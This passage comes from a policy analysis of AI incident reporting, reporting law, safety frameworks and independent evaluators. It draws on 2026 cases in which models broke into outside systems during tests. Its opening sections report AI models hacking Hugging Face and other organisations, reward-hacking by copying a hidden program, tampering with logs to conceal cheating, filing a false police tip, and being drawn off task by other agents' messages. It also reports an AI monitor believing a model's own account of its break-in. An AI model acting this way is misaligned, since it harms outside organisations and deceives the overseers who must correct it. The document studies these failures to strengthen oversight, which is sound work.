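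After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a saved copy from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it with a wider range of such exercises. It then compared the versions for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new branch about 2.8. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that dropping the exercises was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Lineage helped here, since nobody could have run the comparison without the saved copy and a record of what had gone into each version.

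Even so, the missing exercises explain only part of what happened, and Anthropic found no single root cause. In Anthropic's measurements, the older Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but took severely harmful actions in 21% of the simulated cybersecurity runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. So biased reasoning can't by itself explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse. The models also differ in ability and in much of their training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference.

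Anthropic also tested whether rewarding cheating in training could cause this kind of behaviour. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed exercises that models could cheat on. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can have this effect, but it doesn't establish how much cheating in training contributed to what Mythos 5 did.

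OpenAI got somewhat further with its own models. It reviewed their past reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the Hugging Face incident. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program copied it instead and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. But OpenAI too blames a combination of causes, including impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned goal.

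In ordinary software, an engineer can often remove a suspect line of code and run the program again within minutes. To test a suspected cause in training, a developer has to train another version of the model from a saved copy. This takes far more time and computing power, so the developer can test only a few of the many possible causes.

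## Does incident reporting lead to learning?

OpenAI and Anthropic learned a good deal about their own models from the investigations of summer 2026. Incident reporting is meant to share such lessons with other developers and reveal small failures before a large one follows. Aviation shows that this can work, but hospitals that copied aviation collected millions of reports and learned much less from them than they had hoped. The reporting rules for AI are new and mostly cover harm that has already happened, so developers don't have to report many of the most useful warnings.

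### Seven steps from a failure to a lesson

Suppose a pharmacist sees the chatbot confuse two drugs with similar names and stops the customer before he takes the wrong one. Seven things have to happen before the firm and other pharmacies can learn from this near miss, and any of them can go wrong.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Notice the error | The customer takes the wrong drug, and nobody connects his illness with the chatbot |
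| Record it | The firm deletes conversations after a week |
| Report it to someone who can act | The pharmacist is busy or fears blame |
| Analyse the cause | An engineer puts it down to the customer's spelling |
| Change something | The firm adds a rule for those two drugs only |
| Check that the change worked | Nobody tests other pairs of similar names |
| Tell others | The firm's lawyers advise silence |

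If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. A law that made reporting certain would raise the chance only to 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Improving every step to 90% would raise it to about 48%. The steps aren't actually independent, since a firm careless about one is probably careless about the rest. But a reporting duty still does little for a firm that never analyses its reports.

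OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face break-in failed at the fourth step, because responders mostly just repaired the immediate fault.

### People notice what monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents raised by the AI services' monitors, compared with 3.8% for the other services' monitors.

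This was partly because the services and their monitoring were immature. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for ordinary cloud services, which detect problems such as failed requests and slow responses. These monitors can miss a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose, because it arrives on time and the request appears to have succeeded, so users often find and report the problem.

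The 38.3% is not the share of safety hazards that people find. Among the severe incidents studied in depth, about half involved slow or unavailable services and another third failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. The data also end in early 2024, and monitoring has changed a lot since then. But the study gives developers a good reason to have a channel for complaints and someone to read them.

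It also shows how an organisation can resolve an incident without removing its cause. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They resolved 22.4% with improvised measures and 15.2% by restoring an earlier version, and another 19.7% ended without intervention. Quick measures make sense while customers are waiting, and engineers may have repaired the code later. But once the service is working again, people may feel little pressure to finish the analysis.

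### What developers have to report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes "near harm". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm. The laws compared in the paper define only a narrower category of incidents that developers must report.

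In the EU AI Act, this category is the "serious incident", an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the term "critical safety incident", which also covers four kinds of event:

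- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the values it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

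Only the last can apply before anyone has come to harm.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No practical effect yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | In force |
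| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In use, voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not the duty in Article 73 to report their incidents. The duty therefore seems to have applied since August 2026 with no systems to cover. Latvia's central bank still lists the guidance on the duty as a draft.

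Once it takes effect, Article 73 will cover more of the seven steps than a deadline alone would. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission, but the article does not require anyone to tell other developers.

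Sidhu and colleagues note that the New York law adopts California's definition. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

So far these rules have given the public very little to learn from. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their messages. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Commission didn't say when the report arrived or which article it came under, and the report is not public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though its emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

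Regulators are learning somewhat more in private. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned both companies about their models' break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

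### Would the 2026 incidents have counted?

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own tests show how much depends on the wording of these definitions.

| Clause | OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four break-ins | Anthropic's false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** death or serious harm to health | No | No | No |
| **EU:** critical infrastructure | No | No | No |
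| **EU:** fundamental rights | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| **EU:** serious harm to property or environment | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| **California:** model weights, with death or injury | No | No | No |
| **California:** catastrophic harm | No | No | No |
| **California:** loss of control, with death or injury | No | No | No |
| **California:** deception of the developer | Arguable, probably not | No | No |

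The break-ins might be reportable under two clauses of the EU definition. An intruder that reads a database may expose personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. Whether that happened depends on what the databases held. Breaking into a company's systems and making it replace its credentials may also harm its property, but the Act requires that harm to be "serious", a high threshold that it doesn't define. The OECD's definition covers harm to property without requiring it to be serious. The OECD's automated monitor classed Anthropic's break-ins as an incident with realised harm, in an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*.

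It is also unclear which models the EU duty covers. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, but OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it had never released. Agents built on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which strengthens the case that the duty applied. Two of Anthropic's four break-ins raise the same question, because an internal research model carried out one and an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the other. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. Other lawyers doubt that the Act applied at all.

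California's first three clauses don't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause comes closer to applying to OpenAI, whose models left their isolated environment. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tampered with logs to hide cheating. The exception for tests may not apply, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI would have to report only if the deception had also materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to establish from one break-in. The clause doesn't fit Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic saw no attempt by its models to conceal evidence.

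*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the same conclusion about OpenAI's break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, said it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law after the governor vetoed his earlier bill. That August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

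### The warnings that nobody has to report

If actual break-ins are borderline cases, near misses are unlikely to qualify. What OpenAI noticed in late May and on 27 June 2026 had not harmed an outsider, so it would not have met the EU definition. It would have met California's only if the deception clause applied. Yet these warnings could have helped prevent the break-in of 11 to 13 July.

If the law had given OpenAI 15 days to report near misses, a report on the June alert would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. A report on the May warning would have been due by mid-June, early enough to help if the recipient had recognised its importance. OpenAI's own staff, who knew the systems far better, had failed to do so.

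The EU code of practice goes further than the Act on near misses, which Hennis notes appear three times in the code and nowhere in the Act. Signatories must draw on near misses when they identify risks, and must update a model's safety report or reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. These are duties to learn internally, and the code's reporting commitment still covers only serious incidents.

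Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries formally collect them to help detect danger. They leave open whether developers should have to report near misses, because a wider reporting duty would burden both developers and the authorities that read the reports.

Another weakness of deadlines is that they generally start when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, so no deadline started for seven months. A developer that seldom searches its logs will have fewer deadlines to meet than one that searches them thoroughly.

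### What public databases hold

Volunteers and researchers have tried to fill the gap with public collections. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined two of them as of May 2024, the AI Incident Database, which had 657 incidents, and AIAAIC, which had 905. Anyone could submit an incident to either, but few people did. Four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, mostly from American and European news coverage.

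The two databases shared only six data fields, which makes them hard to combine. Neither had enough detail about causes for a thorough analysis. Some AIAAIC entries, such as a complaint that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' pictures, may not count as incidents under other definitions.

Incidents are also hard to count. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July involved six test runs and three organisations, and the OECD's monitor covers them in one entry. Sidhu and colleagues say nobody has settled when one incident ends and the next begins, or how to count the same failure in many copies of a model. A rising count may also reflect wider use. Chen and colleagues found that incidents at Microsoft increased nearly tenfold after GPT-4 came out, and attributed this to the model's popularity.

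These collections can still help developers learn what kinds of things have gone wrong elsewhere. But they can't show how often AI systems fail, and because they depend on the press, they will contain few near misses from inside laboratories.

### Why pilots' reports led to more than hospitals' did

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

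The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report, call the reporter if they have questions, and then remove identifying details. They alert those who can fix the problem, and they publish lessons for everyone who flies. The FAA generally waives the fine or suspension for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though crimes and accidents don't qualify.

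Agarwal and Nene credit the systematic study of aviation incidents with a drastic fall in accidents. Incident reporting surely helped, but it was only one of many changes. After the 1974 crash, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when the plane is nearing the ground.

Hospitals adopted aviation's idea of incident reporting on a much larger scale. The national system for England and Wales, which began in 2003, was receiving more than a million reports a year by the mid-2010s. Carl Macrae, a healthcare safety researcher, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals had collected too many reports and done too little with them. In his account, they had copied aviation's reporting without enough of the investigation that makes it useful. They encouraged staff to report everything and often treated the number of reports as a measure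 of safety, whereas airline safety teams looked for reports that revealed something new and investigated them.

Spending one hour on each of a million incident reports would take 625 analysts a full year, at 1,600 working hours each, and an hour is rarely enough to find out why a patient received the wrong drug. Hospitals mostly investigated their own incidents, using staff who had other duties. People who reported incidents often heard nothing back, which gave them little reason to report again.

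Aviation also had an easier problem than hospitals in some ways. Pilots are on board when something goes wrong. They also share charts, airports and aircraft types, so correcting one misleading chart protects everyone who uses it. A hospital's error may arise from local staffing or the layout of one ward, and the lesson may not apply elsewhere.

AI is closer to aviation in this respect. Many firms build on the same few models, so a developer that corrects a model can protect all of that model's users at once. But the reporting rules for AI resemble the arrangement pilots distrusted. A company reports to the regulator that supervises it, and under the EU AI Act the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. To reduce the fear of reporting, the code of practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may help with borderline cases, but it is much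 weaker than a promise to waive the penalty.

A system closer to aviation's would let individual engineers report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot punish their employer. That body would need enough experts to investigate the surprising reports, and a way to share lessons without publishing instructions for an attack. AI could sort the reports, but leaving the judgment to a model would be risky, since an AI monitor accepted Mythos 5's own account of its break-in.

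In the clearest case of one AI developer learning from another, OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure to speak, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, whereas a near miss has no victim to announce it. Anyone could have seen the wiki takeover online, yet OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before they said anything in public, according to a Reuters report cited by Hennis.

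## Do written records make decisions accountable?

A written record can show who approved a release, when, and which test results that person had seen, but it doesn't make the person accountable by itself. Suppose a manager at the pharmacy chatbot's maker approves a release despite three harmful answers in 1,000, and writes down her reasons. If the firm didn't set a limit beforehand, she can say that three seemed acceptable. If the decision wasn't clearly hers, she can say a committee made it. Holding her accountable also requires that someone who doesn't depend on her can see the test results, and that she faces a consequence if she was wrong, such as losing the authority to approve releases.

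### What twelve companies promised

By 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, as they had agreed to do at a summit in Seoul the year before. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from the risk-management framework of Campos and colleagues. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

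The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who audits it, so it matters most for accountability. It also has the widest gap. Stelling and colleagues suggest that banks and nuclear plants worked out these arrangements long ago but AI companies haven't adopted them, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

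The companies did best at explaining how they make decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, although nine scored 25% or less for naming people responsible for the risks. They did much worse at defining how much risk they would tolerate. All twelve scored below 25% on this, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that an outsider can't check. Seven did not promise any internal audit of their risk management, and none promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

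### What the grades leave out

These grades are for documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its document. A firm with careful staff would score badly if its policy were only two pages long. The criteria cover whether a firm promises a procedure, not whether the procedure is any good, so a firm that promised an annual audit and hired an incompetent auditor would score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits and that grading involves judgment. They published their reasons for each of the 780 scores so that readers can disagree.

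The peer ceiling probably makes the industry look slightly better than it is. It takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, so any overly generous grading tends to raise it. It also assumes that one company could keep all these promises at once. Some of the best scores came from companies outside the frontier, for whom ambitious promises may be less burdensome. One of them, G42, came third overall. The researchers disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

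The grades are more useful for following one company over time, since a change in the text is a fact that anyone can confirm.

### Promises that moved

In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI set specific capability thresholds and promised that outsiders would test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. In August xAI published the final framework without the thresholds or the promise of outside safeguard testing, saying only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

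The thresholds were only in a draft, so dropping them is hard to call a breach. The case for calling the missing model card a breach is stronger. In both cases, critics could use what xAI had written to show exactly what had changed or was missing.

Google DeepMind made a less dramatic revision to its framework. One version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI dangerously speeding up AI research. The next compared the speed-up only with "historical rates". Outsiders could have tried to check the company against the first wording, but they can check very little against the second.

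Neither company published a clear justification for these changes, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. Anthropic arguably made a bigger retreat in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but it published its reasoning at length. This let critics respond to the reasoning, though it gave them no way to hold Anthropic to the old commitment.

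Companies can also choose which of their promises to be judged by. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic in giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI didn't mention that pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling a weaker promise, made by companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly do fulfill it.

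### What a broken promise costs

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as a violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $300 million.

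A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will pause" takes on a legal risk that its competitor avoids by writing "we may consider pausing". To prevent this, the law would have to require some specific commitments.

Penalties may also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a judgment it had published in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the lapse. If each such admission led to a large fine, companies might search their records less carefully. A penalty waiver for prompt reports, like the one pilots have, could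 work here too.

### METR inside Anthropic

Most outside reviewers see only what the company has chosen to write down. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR much broader access for an independent investigation. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have Anthropic's permission to share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary.

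Anthropic announced these terms on 9 September 2026, and eight weeks from then was early November. On 5 December, METR's front page featured its report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident but no findings on Anthropic's four incidents.

METR has published other reviews of Anthropic, and the terms for these reviews changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out two weeks later.

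| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research acceleration, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto or redact the review | To redact non-public information, though METR could say that it had |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

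Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research might increase the risks METR was assessing. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers now have to trust METR's summary instead of Anthropic's.

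### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. He also thinks METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

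METR's record weakens the first objection, that reviewers who are friendly with a company may go easy on it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR thought revealed little about the overall risk.

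The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic now gives six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's and cannot veto what they publish. The evaluators can embarrass the company, which may change some decisions. But they can't block a release, and the arrangement is voluntary, so it can end.

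How evaluators are funded is another difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to provide evaluators. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

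### Nearly twice as fast

Much can depend on the reviewer even when a company has fixed a criterion, as a disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the two apparently disagreed about whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold.

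*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

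Anthropic publicly reported the result as a pass, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. If the estimate had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, which would be very precise for such a vague quantity, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in July were low. It disagreed about the early warning threshold, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

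The threshold was still useful, because without it there would have been nothing to disagree about. But the public learned how close the result was only because an outsider had read the private report and could disclose this. A company could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how to treat uncertain results. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, applying stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out the dangerous ability.

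### OpenAI's dismissals

Reviewers also depend on employees, who know which documents to ask for and which official explanations are incomplete. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about contact with METR.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company was not more specific.

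The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

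Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety, and a company may enforce a rule honestly but choose a punishment that frightens everyone else. OpenAI presumably has a thorough file on its decision to dismiss the researchers, but it hasn't published the messages, the rule or the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't judge which of these happened or check the decision. Some of that material may be properly confidential.

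The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who was right. The fired researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to work and speak as they had before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which relays reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. The three researchers aren't neutral witnesses, but an engineer who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator will probably hesitate before answering the evaluator's next question.

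They addressed their letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee. Stelling and colleagues had given OpenAI's framework 90% for each of those two bodies, but 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its whistleblower policy came without a commitment not to retaliate. Anthropic's framework scored 90% on that criterion.

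Companies could avoid some of these disputes by putting permission in writing before an investigation starts. Anthropic's agreement with METR does this in general terms by letting employees share confidential information. A more detailed version could list what staff must withhold, such as model weights, and name someone who can settle doubtful cases quickly. Employees would then know the rules, and a company that dismissed someone could show which rule they had broken.

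### Power's warning

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a broader argument against relying on records in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors usually can't observe how well a hospital heals people or a university teaches, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling its own quality, which leaves documents they can inspect. Organisations then learn to produce those documents. Some set up a compliance office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else works as before. In others, the audit changes the work itself, and staff spend their time on whatever leaves evidence. Either way, Power argued, the audit can reassure people without giving them much knowledge of how good the work is. When an audited organisation fails, people tend to blame that particular audit and demand more auditing.

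Suppose an auditor asks the pharmacy chatbot's maker what share of complaints it closes within 30 days. The firm can reach 100% by closing difficult complaints before resolving them. If it does, its records will look excellent, but the audit will have made the chatbot slightly more dangerous by leading the firm to leave hazards uncorrected.

Power's description fits some AI commitments closely. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic wrote a capability report, but not that the report was correct.

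The best reply is that the problem Power describes arises when auditors examine only an organisation's description of itself, and they can do more than that. In its November assessment, METR used private data and challenged how Anthropic had described its own results. Preparing for an audit can also uncover things nobody has written about. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR, and a procedure for producing tidy documents would not have led it to look there.

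An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this reply. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants polluted less. The researchers had changed who chose and paid the auditors and whether anyone checked their work, so the improvement had little to do with the form the auditors filled in.

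Frontier AI companies still choose their own evaluators, and at least one pays them. Having someone else choose and pay the evaluators would probably make their reports more honest, as it did for pollution audits in Gujarat. Checking the evaluators' work would be harder than checking a pollution audit, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but there is no agreed way to measure how much AI has sped up a laboratory's research.

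## Has mandatory process reduced harm in other industries?

Requiring organisations to follow a safety process has reduced harm in some other industries, but studies have found anything from no detectable benefit to a fall of nearly half in deaths after surgery. Researchers also struggle to separate the effect of a process from the character of the organisations that adopt it, especially with voluntary certificates, because careful firms may be more likely to apply.

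### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a management system standard for workplace health and safety. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required no particular level of performance, so a dangerous factory could in principle be certified.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones, using certification companies' records for 1995 to 2016 and the US government's injury data for individual workplaces. BSI, a company that sells such certificates, puts the number of certified workplaces in the analysis at roughly 300 in *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, its report on an earlier draft of the paper.

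The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 7 a year at a certified factory and from 12 to 11 at a similar uncertified one. The certified factory's drop is larger by two, so the estimated effect of certification is two fewer injuries a year. By this method, certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

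The study also found a selection effect. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Each additional case of injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years, according to *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, a podcast about the draft by the certification company LRQA. A customer who picks a certified supplier will therefore tend to get a safer one, even if certification did not make that supplier safer.

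Difference-in-differences compares each workplace with its own past, which removes any advantage that stays constant but not a change that arrives together with the certificate. If a factory hires a new safety manager who replaces the old machines and also applies for certification, the effect of the new machines would be counted as an effect of the certificate. A run of bad luck can also distort the result. In two Spanish studies mentioned in the podcast, firms that sought certification had worse accident rates than others at the time. If some of them applied after an unusually bad year, their injuries would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Matching workplaces on their past injuries reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

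A larger study found no benefit after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the certified workplaces two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The study also found no overall reduction in less severe reportable accidents.

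The Danish workplaces may have been safer from the start, or they may have improved while preparing for the audit. If they improved while preparing, the process did reduce accidents, but a comparison that starts on the date of the certificate would miss the reduction. Dyreborg and colleagues could not tell which had happened.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. The Danish estimates each have a margin of error of about 12%. If we treat them as independent, the change in relative risk between the two dates could be anything from an 18% fall to an 18% rise. An 18% fall would be almost as large as the benefit in the American study. The true range is probably narrower, because the same workplaces appear in both Danish estimates. Together, the studies suggest that certification may reduce injuries by up to about a fifth, and that part of any gap between certified and uncertified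 firms existed before certification.

### From volunteers to everyone

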